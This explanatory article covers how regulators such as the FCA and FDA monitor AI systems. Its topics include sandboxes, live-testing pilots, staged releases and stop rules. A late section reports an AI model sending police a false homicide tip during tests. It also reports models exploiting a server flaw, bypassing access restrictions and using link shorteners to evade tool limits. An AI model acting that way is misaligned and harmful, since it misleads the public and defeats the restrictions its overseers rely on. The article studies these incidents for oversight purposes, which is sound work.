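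Long reliance on AI can also gradually weaken people's knowledge, judgment and confidence, which Mills calls cognitive erosion. A new supervisor who has only read an agent's summaries may not know what a suspicious loan file looks like. Supervisors could protect against this by working through some cases before they see the agent's conclusions. This takes time, but it also produces independent judgments to compare with the agent's.

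### Reasons that hold up in court

Firms can challenge the FCA's enforcement decisions before a tribunal, where a model's high risk score would be a poor argument against a lender. The usual reply is that AI should only point investigators to the evidence. If an agent finds that a lender's summaries omit a charge, the FCA can build its case on the summaries, the dates and the customers' losses, and how the agent found the omission may matter little.

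This reply is convincing for fines, because the FCA has to prove its case from records. It is less convincing for smaller decisions that rest on the score itself. A firm that has to answer a costly request, or waits months because a tool put its application in the slow queue, is burdened even if the FCA never accuses it of anything, and it may never learn that AI played a part. If the tool tends to pick small firms because their data are messier, no single firm could see the pattern.

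Mills's glossary distinguishes explainability, which concerns how a system works technically, from intelligibility, which is whether a person can understand what the system did, what it means for them and what they can do about it. A firm disputing a request mostly needs intelligibility. The FCA could tell the firm which figures prompted the request and how to correct them, even if nobody could explain every step inside the model. To do that a year later, the FCA would need a record of the model version, the data the agent used, the original draft and the supervisor's changes. The audit protocols and agent identities that Mills recommends could supply much of that record.

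### Skills and access to models

Public bodies have to compete with banks and AI companies for people who can run such systems. Hundreds of people applied for two senior AI posts at the FCA, one of which involves leading about 70 people working on technology security and disruption. That doesn't show how many applicants were qualified or how long those hired will stay. This approach also requires ordinary supervisors to know enough about AI to question it, and Mills expects this to take substantial retraining.

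The FCA has less control over its access to good models. Mills argues that regulators and firms will need many of the same capabilities as the criminals who attack the financial system. If the FCA rents a leading model, it depends on a supplier that may also serve the firms it supervises, and it may have to send that supplier confidential data. Running an open model on its own computers would keep the data in-house and let the FCA decide when the model changes, but the FCA would need more technical staff and might have to accept a less capable model.

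A regulator that rents a model can also lose access to it. A regulator that relied on Claude Fable 5 would have had to replace its own tool during the June 2026 suspension, when firms that used the model were switching to substitutes and most needed monitoring.

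## What pilots and regulatory sandboxes have shown

Several regulators have set up small trials in which firms test AI under supervision. Regulators could make good use of these trials to learn how quickly a firm notices that its model has changed, because they can ask the firm to record everything. But Britain's FCA has so far published more about who took part in its trials than about what the participants' monitoring caught.

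### Sandboxes and live tests

A regulatory sandbox lets firms test products under a regulator's supervision. The FCA runs some sandboxes with invented customers and others with real ones. Its Supercharged Sandbox supplies data and computing power for experiments, while its older Regulatory Sandbox, open since 2016, lets firms try new products on real consumers. AI Live Testing, which began in October 2025, also involves real customers but is only for AI systems that are nearly ready to launch.

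One big advantage of studying monitoring with invented customers is that the organizers can cause faults on purpose. Suppose a lender is testing a tool that summarizes loans. On a day they keep secret, the organizers swap the tool's model for one that leaves out the early-repayment charge in 5% of summaries, then time how long the lender's staff take to report the problem. After 20 such trials with larger and smaller faults, the organizers would know roughly how quickly the monitoring catches faults and which ones it misses.

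Doing this to real borrowers would be wrong, so in a live test the organizers have to wait for a change. If the lender reports none, they can't easily tell whether the model stayed the same or changed without anyone noticing. But a live test includes things that are hard to invent, such as customers who misread a summary, complaints that arrive late, and staff who are busy with other work. A lender could combine the two methods by sending copies of real applications to the faulty model and withholding its summaries from customers. That would test the automatic monitors on real data, but not the complaints process, because customers wouldn't see the summaries.

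### The Supercharged Sandbox

According to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page, 22 of the 132 firms that applied took part in the first cohort, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The FCA chose 21 organizations from 199 applications for the second cohort, which started on 13 July 2026 and has access until 31 December. Participants get a secure cloud environment, synthetic data that imitates real financial records, and expert help. The second cohort can also use Anthropic's Claude. Their projects include payments made by AI agents, fraud detection and services for vulnerable consumers.

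The FCA asks applicants for a realistic testing plan and intended outcomes that can be assessed. It has published the themes, the dates, a list of accepted firms for the second cohort and a video of the first cohort's showcase, but no account of what each firm measured, how often, or what failed. In the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox Showcase (January 2026) video Transcript* (2026), one delegate says people in the industry half expect the regulator to forbid ambitious uses of AI, and welcomes the chance to experiment before spending much time and money. That chance benefits firms, but it isn't evidence about customers. NayaOne's *Inside the FCA’s Supercharged Sandbox Showcase* (2026) stresses how rigorous the five months of testing were, but NayaOne supplies technology for the sandbox.

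Suppliers released many new models in the summer the second cohort started, so any participant renting a model had a good chance of having it replaced during the program. A sandbox is a safe place to practice handling a replacement, because a bad update there harms no customers. The FCA hasn't said whether any participant practiced this.

### AI Live Testing

The FCA (2026) lists seven firms in the first cohort of AI Live Testing, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and eight in the second, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Scottish Widows, a pensions company owned by Lloyds, is in both. The second cohort is testing uses such as support for investors, explanations of credit scores, payments by AI agents and checks for money laundering.

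The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* divides the work into three phases:

1. Discovery. The firm, the FCA and Advai, a company that specializes in testing AI, discuss what the system is for, how it works, who oversees it and what could go wrong.
2. Framework validation. They examine whether the firm's tests, safeguards and monitoring address those risks, and whether the testing is feasible.
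3. Testing and evaluation. The firm runs the system with real customers and monitors it against the risks and measures from the second phase. The participants then assess the findings together.

The firm does the monitoring itself. The FCA "may ask" to see the monitoring information, and its terms don't specify how often the firm must check or report. The FCA expected each cohort to take about six months, depending on how long a firm needed to collect enough data. It says the scheme is exploratory and not an audit or a certificate of compliance.

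Participants must discuss any material change in their "use case" with the FCA, and may lose their place because of the change. This rule is a kind of change trigger, but a supplier's update wouldn't necessarily set it off, because a bank can keep using a chatbot for the same purpose, with the same customers, after its supplier has replaced the model.

Towers (2026), in *AI Live Testing*, explains that the FCA looks at the whole system in the firm that deploys it, including human oversight and controls on inputs and outputs, because the risks depend on how the firm uses the model. This approach suits a regulator concerned with customers, but it requires someone to deliberately record model versions. Otherwise, a change in the model's behavior could look like a problem with the firm's own controls.

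Firms had warned the FCA about hidden updates before the scheme began. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses. Some respondents said suppliers continuously update large models inside other products without users seeing it. Others said a model can behave very differently in use than it did in earlier tests. Some wanted firms to track changes in the model and also "outcome drift", meaning changes in who gets accepted, denied or flagged. Only 15 respondents were regulated firms. The other 52 included consultancies and technology companies, some of which could profit from more monitoring. But the experiments with hourly prompts have since confirmed that customers can't see many updates.

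The scheme probably contains useful evidence. Suppose each of the 15 places involved one rented model for six months, and the models changed at the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues measured, 0.86 times a year. We would then expect about six changes, with about a 1 in 600 chance of none. The true number could be much lower, because some firms may run their own models or use suppliers that change theirs less often. Any second-cohort firm that relied on Claude Fable 5 would also have had to replace it at short notice when that model was suspended.

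An evaluation report was originally due at the end of a process lasting about 12 months. In January 2026 the FCA planned to publish it late that year, but by April it had moved the date to the first quarter of 2027. Its October guide to good and poor practice, which draws on its work in both AI schemes, gave firms advice based partly on live testing before the evaluation had come out and while the second cohort was still at work.

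### Trials outside British finance

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's banks, announced a sandbox for generative AI in August 2024. That December it admitted ten banks with 15 proposed uses, including fraud prevention and customer service. The same month, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, chose five medical AI technologies for its AI Airlock pilot. One of the five was itself a monitoring tool, a service from Newton's Tree that checks hospital AI for signs that its performance is drifting.

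In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organizations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants learned mostly about testing. General benchmarks were a poor guide to the risks of a particular use, and testers often had to create their own data. They also found it useful to check the steps inside an application as well as its final answer, and learned to be careful when using language models as graders. The pilot took a few months, long enough to find existing faults but not to follow many updates.

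Utah's pilot gives AI more independence than the other schemes do. On 5 October 2026 the state began letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

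| Scheme | Participants | Dates | What they test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Sandbox | 22 firms, then 21 organizations | September 2025 to January 2026; July to December 2026 | Prototypes, with synthetic data available |
| AI Live Testing | Seven firms, then eight | From October 2025; April to December 2026 | Systems used with real customers |
| Hong Kong's sandbox, first cohort | Ten banks | Chosen in December 2024 | 15 uses of generative AI |
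| AI Airlock pilot | Five technologies | December 2024 to spring 2025 | Regulatory problems raised by medical AI |
| Singapore's assurance pilot | 17 organizations and 16 testers | February to May 2025 | Working applications, examined by outside testers |
| Utah's acne pilot | One company | From 5 October 2026 | Prescriptions for real patients |

For outcome monitoring, it matters whether the model changed during the test, whether anyone noticed, and how long that took. The FCA has not yet published an evaluation that answers these questions for either of its schemes. The organizers in Hong Kong, in Singapore and at the MHRA mainly tried out uses, tests and regulatory methods, and did not set out to measure how quickly firms notice a supplier's update. Utah's pilot is only two months old.

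Utah's design sets the amount of human review in advance. If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3%, by the rule of three. After 500 cases without a mistake, the limit is about 0.6%. These limits hold only if the physician recognizes every mistake, later patients resemble the early ones, and the system stays the same.

If the supplier updated the model after the 400th patient, only the last 100 cases would be evidence about the new version, and the upper limit for that version would still be 3%. The weekly sample might not reveal the difference quickly. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the share of unsuitable ones from 1% to 5%. The chance of finding at least one mistake in a weekly sample would rise from about 18% to 64%, so a single mistake would be only weak evidence that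 the model had got worse. A state could deal with this by restarting the patient count after each material change, so that the next 100 prescriptions would again need a physician's approval.

The physician's review also avoids much of the wait for outcomes, because a doctor can judge a prescription on the day the AI writes it. That judgment is still a proxy for the outcome, since a reasonable prescription can irritate a patient's skin, and somebody would have to contact the patient later to find out.

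### What earlier research measured

Researchers have studied financial sandboxes for years, mostly to find out whether they help firms. The best-known study, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024), covers the FCA's Regulatory Sandbox. Because the sandbox admitted firms in successive groups, the researchers could compare firms that had already entered with similar ones that entered later. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and took out more patents.

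Later entrants are a good comparison group because they had passed the same selection process. Comparing participants with ordinary start-ups might only have shown that the FCA picks promising firms. But investors' confidence is a poor measure of how customers fare. A lender that approves too many loans can grow quickly and attract investment for a year before its borrowers start to default.

The FCA's recent accounts have the same gap. *Innovation Insights*, which the FCA published in April 2026, describes Amplifi, a firm that uses AI to make financial and legal disclosures clearer. Amplifi took part in the Regulatory Sandbox in 2022 and 2023, returned in 2026, and raised about £2.7 million. The FCA doesn't report how many more customers understood the disclosures. Another firm, Count Finance, tested fully automated financial advice in the live market. The FCA says the test examined the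 accuracy and reliability of the advice, the firm's internal controls and its reporting, and helped the regulator explore safeguards. The FCA doesn't give an error rate or say whether the algorithm changed during the test.

These tests also cover few firms. The FCA received about 95 applications to the Regulatory Sandbox in 2025 and accepted about 12 (13%). Across that scheme and a related advice service, 87% of applicants were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. We may not learn much from their experience about a large bank, where separate teams buy the model, run the chatbot and read the complaints.

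### How far the results would generalize

AI Live Testing includes several large banks, and it selects for careful firms. Applicants must have identified their system's risks and done some testing before launch. They must also be able to show how they would test the system live and be willing to share their findings with the FCA. The firms most likely to miss a model change probably wouldn't apply, and if they did, the FCA would have good reason to turn them down. More than 75% of UK financial firms now use AI, according to the FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), and most of them haven't gone through anything like this selection.

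Even if all 15 firms noticed a change in their model, the share of similar firms that would miss one could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. This calculation assumes the participants are a random sample of firms, which they aren't.

Participants also get unusual help from FCA and Advai specialists, who discuss the risks with them and examine their monitoring before the live phase starts. A short detection time would therefore show what a firm can do with expert support, and an ordinary firm might take much longer. A long detection time would be more informative, because if a bank with this much help took two months to notice that its supplier had replaced a model, most banks without help would probably do no better.

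Six months is also too short for some outcomes. Even the earliest loan defaults take about four months, so a six-month test could catch them only on loans made in its first two months. It would miss nearly all the borrowers who pay for a while and then stop. The live phase may be even shorter, because firms have to complete discovery and validation first. A test of this length is much better for catching faults that affect customers immediately, such as wrong answers from a chatbot.

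Without a comparison group, even a clear change in outcomes is hard to interpret. Suppose complaints fall by 20% after a bank introduces an AI assistant. The assistant may be better than the old service, but the bank may also have hired more staff for the test, or customers may have had fewer problems that season. If the bank kept a randomly chosen half of its customers on the old service, it could separate the assistant's effect from these other causes. It could test a model update the same way, by giving the new version to half of its customers first.

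The FCA plans to use cohorts more in its innovation services because they help produce comparable evidence, and it has begun with firms testing stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Comparable evidence will be harder to produce for AI. Experian's explanations of credit scores and a bank's money-laundering checks have different customers and different kinds of error, so an average across them would mean little. The time from a model change to its detection is one of the few figures that every participant could report in the same way.

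Firms may not want to report their failures. Some respondents to the FCA's proposal asked it to keep live testing separate from ordinary supervision, and a few wanted a safe harbor for firms that share their failures. Their worry is understandable, since lawyers at Latham & Watkins expect supervisors to examine firms' use of AI more closely, according to LawFuel. Anonymous results would help, but the FCA has named the participants and described the kinds of system they are testing. With seven or eight firms in a cohort, readers could probably guess which one had a problem with its credit-score tool.

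### Pilots as a way to develop methods

Defenders of these schemes can reply that most of this criticism misses their purpose, because a regulator doesn't run a pilot with seven firms to estimate how often AI goes wrong across an industry. In its original proposal, the FCA said it would explore "output-driven validation methods", which means judging a model by its results. Towers says working with firms helps the FCA apply broad principles and shows it the problems firms face. When the first cohort started, the FCA said the project would inform its future approach to AI.

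A good reason to run the pilots is that they help supervisors learn to judge how well an AI system must perform. Respondents to the FCA's consultation asked, for example, whether 90% accuracy is good enough or a system needs 95%, and whether an AI system has to beat the people it replaces or only match them. No general rule could answer these questions for both a fraud filter and a pension adviser. A supervisor who has worked through them with a few firms will be better prepared to challenge the next one. The small number of firms in a pilot matters less for this purpose, and the close attention each firm gets is an advantage.

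The organizers of a pilot meant to develop monitoring methods should test whether those methods work by trying them on changes whose timing is known. The Supercharged Sandbox could do this easily and safely because it already has synthetic data and no customers to harm. One team could change a model or its system prompt without telling the others, as in the earlier example, and supervisors could practice interpreting the alarms that followed.

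For AI Live Testing, the FCA could ask each firm for a short record of every model change, including when it happened, when the firm noticed, and how it noticed. Some firms won't know when a change happened. They could ask their suppliers or search their saved replies, and if neither gives the date, the FCA should record it as unknown. Many respondents wanted the FCA to publish anonymized case studies, and one said that firms "are often more convinced by peer examples than theoretical advice." A case study in which a bank took three weeks to discover an update would probably teach other firms more than one in which everything worked.

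## Limiting the pace of change and acting on a warning

Even without faster observation, a bank that takes three weeks to discover an update can still limit the damage if only a few customers received the new version, or if it can switch the system off the same day.

### Fixed versions and notice

The simplest way to limit change is for firms to use a pinned version of a model for important decisions and test each replacement before most customers encounter it. Firms can then compare the new version with the old one, and go back to the old one if they need to. But the filters and prompts around a pinned model can still change, and so can the behavior of the people it is used on. For example, a fraud model that never changes will get worse as fraudsters adapt to it.

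A firm can use a pinned version only until the supplier retires it. To replace a lending model safely, a firm might need 30 days to prepare its tests, a week to make loans with the new version, and 90 days to see which of those loans go wrong, a little over four months in total. Suppliers often give three months' notice or less, so many lenders would have to switch before they knew the result of their trial. A supervisor can't order an unregulated supplier to keep an old model running, but it could expect firms to negotiate notice periods longer than their outcome lag.

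Pinning also delays repairs. If attackers learn how to make a chatbot reveal account details, customers remain exposed while the firm tests a fix. The usual solution is an emergency route that lets the firm install a security fix immediately, record it, and test it afterwards. Firms could abuse this route by labeling ordinary updates as security fixes. Real security fixes can also go too far, as the biology filter on Claude Fable 5 did.

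Holding changes back also makes each one bigger. A firm that updates its AI once a year takes on a year's worth of changes at once, and if results get worse, it will struggle to work out why.

### A small release first

In a staged release, a firm gives an update to a small share of customers and expands the release only if the results are good. This limits the harm even when detection is slow.

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions a day, and 1% turn out badly. An update raises this rate to 3%, which adds 200 bad decisions a day if every customer gets the update. Outcomes take 90 days to appear, and a cumulative-sum chart that allows one false alarm per 10,000 cases needs about 700 known outcomes to detect the rise.

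| Share of customers given the update | Extra bad decisions a day | Time to collect 700 cases | Extra bad decisions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | Under two hours | 18,014 |
| 10% | 20 | 17 hours | 1,814 |
| 1% | 2 | 7 days | 194 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 70 days | 32 |

The 700 cases include about 14 extra bad decisions, however many customers get the update. The rest of the harm builds up during the 90 days in which nobody can see any outcomes, and it shrinks in proportion to the release. (At full release, this chart could give a false alarm every day. A much stricter threshold would add less than an hour to detection.)

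The cap holds only if the lender keeps the update at 1% until the outcomes are known. If it widened the release to everyone over two weeks, it would catch crashes and obvious mistakes, but all its customers would have had the new model for about eleven weeks before the first bad loans appeared.

Delaying a good update does harm. Suppose an update would halve the lender's bad decisions, from 100 a day to 50. Limiting it to 1% of customers for 97 days would allow about 4,800 bad decisions that a full release would have avoided. With the harmful update, the same wait prevents about 17,800. If every update were like one of these two, the long wait would be worthwhile only if more than about one in five were harmful. Good testing before release should make harmful updates rarer than that, which weakens the case for holding every update for months. Holding the good update for one week would allow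 only about 350 avoidable bad decisions, and a week is long enough to catch many faults that customers notice immediately.

The lender should randomly choose which customers get an update first, because staff and enthusiasts may like an update that harms other people. OpenAI's trial users, for example, approved of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. If 2% of customers are bereaved, even a random 1% of all customers would include only about two bereaved people a day, so the lender would need to test separately for harm to them. A firm that rents its model can stage a release by sending a few requests to the new pinned version, but it can't do this with an alias.

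### Change control plans for medical devices

Regulators can also approve changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, normally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies and can then make them without another submission.

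The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the FDA's 2025 version keeps. For software that flags possible skin cancer in photographs, they might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, why it is needed and how often to expect it | Retrain once a year on new photographs; accept images from a new camera |
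| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, tests with pass marks set in advance, and how to release the update and tell users | Test on photographs the developers haven't seen; release only if the software still finds 95% of cancers |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Check whether the new camera makes errors more likely on dark skin |

The FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting input from new equipment, and improving the device for a particular group of patients it already covers. A plan must keep the device within its intended use, so the skin-cancer software couldn't start diagnosing heart disease under its plan. The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers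 limit how far these updates can go.

If a retrained model fails its test, the manufacturer can keep the old one. Releasing the failed model anyway would break the plan, and the FDA could seize the product or seek an injunction. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission.

Two features deal with the problem of many small changes. The impact assessment must cover the cumulative effect of all the modifications, and the FDA's suggested questions include how the manufacturer will compare each new version with earlier ones, including the original. Many US devices get to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan, the manufacturer of the new device must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, from before any changes under the plan, so a series of acceptable changes doesn't automatically lower the standard for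 the next product.

Some changes fall outside the system. If a manufacturer judges a change too minor to need a submission, it doesn't need a plan for that change and generally only has to document it. As with the disclosure laws for frontier models, much depends on the company's own judgment of what is significant.

Only a minority of AI devices on the American market have such a plan, and there is little public evidence on whether patients do better or worse under one. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will track adverse events for different updates. Publishing adverse event figures by version would be a good start, because researchers could then compare approved updates with the devices they replaced.

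A bank could copy much of this. Its plan for a loan-summary tool might allow a newer model from the same supplier if the model mentioned the early-repayment charge in at least 98% of 2,000 test summaries, and forbid any change that let the tool recommend a loan. But device manufacturers usually know what they are going to change, while a bank renting a general-purpose model doesn't know what its supplier will change next, so the bank's plan would have to specify the tests a new version must pass instead of describing the version. The bank would also need to pin the model version, since the supplier could otherwise update it without notice before the bank had run the tests.

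### Deciding in advance when to stop

A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. A manager with sales targets can always argue that a bad week's figures are noise, so the firm should agree beforehand which results require stopping the system, who can stop it, and what will replace it.

For example, a lender could have people grade 100 loan summaries a day and switch back to the previous model if five or more omit the early-repayment charge. If 1% of summaries normally omit it, this rule would trigger an unnecessary switch about once every ten months. If an update raised the rate to 5%, the rule would have a 56% chance of triggering a switch on the first day and a 92% chance within three days.

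Software can apply some stop rules before any harm happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This suits actions that are recognizably wrong when the model attempts them, but not decisions such as approving an unaffordable loan, which usually don't look wrong at the time.

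Returning to the old version (a rollback) is often the fastest response, but the old version must still be available. The firm should also practice the switch, because prompts and other software it has adapted to the new model may not work with the old one. A rollback doesn't undo past decisions. The lender still has to find the customers who received bad summaries, which requires version records, and put things right for them.

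If there is no safe version to return to, people can take over the decisions, though probably not all of them. Handling 10,000 decisions a day at ten minutes each would take more than 200 people. A firm could keep enough staff for urgent cases and let the rest wait. During a 1% trial, the 100 affected decisions a day would take two or three people, which is another advantage of starting with a small trial.

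### A false tip in Philadelphia

In one recent case, a model's action was visible immediately, but no one noticed it for more than two months. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The company had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips about the case. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description of the killer, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes.

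Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions allows anything its writers didn't think of. The FDA's plans instead list the significant changes that are allowed and require review for other significant changes. If Anthropic had let the model submit forms only on approved sites, the tip would have been blocked even if nobody had thought of police websites.

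Anthropic told the police that it discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It informed them on 7 October, nine days later, and published its account on 9 October. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable." The police had the tip in their records throughout, but it had been marked as spam and never reached a detective. They didn't explain why, so it isn't clear whether a better-written tip would have got through.

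Detection took nearly 90% of the 81 days before the police heard about the false statement. There was no outcome lag, because the statement existed as soon as the model submitted it and anyone reading the log could have recognized it as false. Faster reporting could have saved at most nine days, though that would matter a great deal if detectives were following a false lead.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this incident with three other kinds of behavior: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July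 and September. It briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites and notified each agency. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behavior to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task, and that the company is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. The Philadelphia tip looks more like the result of a gap in the instructions than of persistence.

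The company also stopped the activity that had made the incidents possible. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny quotes the company's condition for restoring access: confirmation that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these." This is a sensible stop rule, but it would have been more useful if it had been in place in July. Anthropic could stop without disrupting customers because these were its own tests, but a bank that cut off its customer service tool would leave customers waiting.

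### What the FCA can stop, and how quickly

If a firm won't stop a harmful system, Britain's FCA can force it to. Some of the FCA's powers take effect within days, but they mostly apply to one firm at a time.

| FCA action | Usual speed | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Agree restrictions with the firm | Days | One firm |
| Impose restrictions that take effect immediately | Days | One firm |
| Order a firm to withdraw a misleading promotion | Days | One promotion |
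| Make temporary product rules without consulting first | Weeks to months | The whole market, for up to 12 months |
| Require an independent expert's review | Months | One firm |
| Consult on and make ordinary rules | Months, sometimes over a year | The whole market |
| Investigate and fine | Often years | One firm or person |

The FCA can impose restrictions immediately only if it reasonably considers it necessary for them to take effect at once. The firm can object and take the case to a tribunal, but the restrictions can apply in the meantime. A flag from an AI tool wouldn't be enough by itself, so supervisors would need to confirm the harm from customer files first.

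The FCA acted this quickly in the Wirecard scandal. On 18 June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard said its auditors couldn't find €1.9 billion, and a week later it filed for insolvency. On 26 June the FCA made Wirecard's British card business stop all regulated activity, to protect customers' money. The FCA lifted the restrictions within four days, but until then people who used prepaid cards and apps that relied on Wirecard couldn't get at their money, and some had no other account. Stopping a widely used AI system could do similar damage if the firms that relied on it had no fallback.

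Acting across a whole market takes longer. London Capital & Finance, which sold high-risk "mini-bonds" to ordinary savers, collapsed in January 2019. In November the FCA announced a temporary ban on marketing such products to most retail investors. Even though the FCA used its power to skip consultation, the ban took effect on 1 January 2020, eleven months after the collapse. Permanent rules replaced it a year later.

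These powers are poorly suited to a faulty shared model. The FCA could restrict fifty insurers that used it, but would have to deal with each one separately. It generally can't order the model's supplier to restore the old version. The exception is a supplier that the Treasury has designated as critical to the financial system, which regulators oversee directly. The FCA could save time by asking firms now for stop rules that cover shared models. Once it had confirmed a fault, it could ask all fifty insurers to use rollback plans they had already tested.

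### Should firms prove stability first?

People who want firms to prove stability before launch can point to how quickly evidence goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks." If a lender can't keep its model unchanged for the length of a trial, the trial is weak evidence about the system its customers will use. Brundage and colleagues also argue that independent scrutiny would make people more confident about using AI where the stakes are high, so stricter checks might speed up adoption in the long run.

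The argument against delay is that the existing service also harms people. According to Mills, only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, and £300 billion sits in accounts paying little interest. If a new AI tool could move 1% of that money into accounts paying two percentage points more, a six-month delay would cost savers about £30 million in interest. This assumes the tool works, which a trial would test. Mills thinks AI's pace is no reason to "rush to write rules."

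Pre-approval would also be a lot of work for the regulator. If each of the FCA's roughly 35,500 firms submitted one change plan a year and each plan took two days to review, the FCA would need more than 300 reviewers. Setting up pre-approval could also be slow. The FDA first proposed change control plans for AI in April 2019 and issued its final guidance in December 2024. Small firms would probably find the paperwork hardest, and might keep an old AI system to avoid it.

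Proof of stability seems worth demanding only for some decisions. A chatbot that explains how to reset a password can change every week if the firm watches for complaints and can roll it back within an hour. A model that approves loans or refuses insurance claims can do months of damage before its results are known, so a pinned version and a small first release are reasonable conditions for using it. The firm's board could approve the change plan, and the FCA could inspect a sample of plans and check whether firms had followed them. Most updates could then go ahead without waiting for the regulator.
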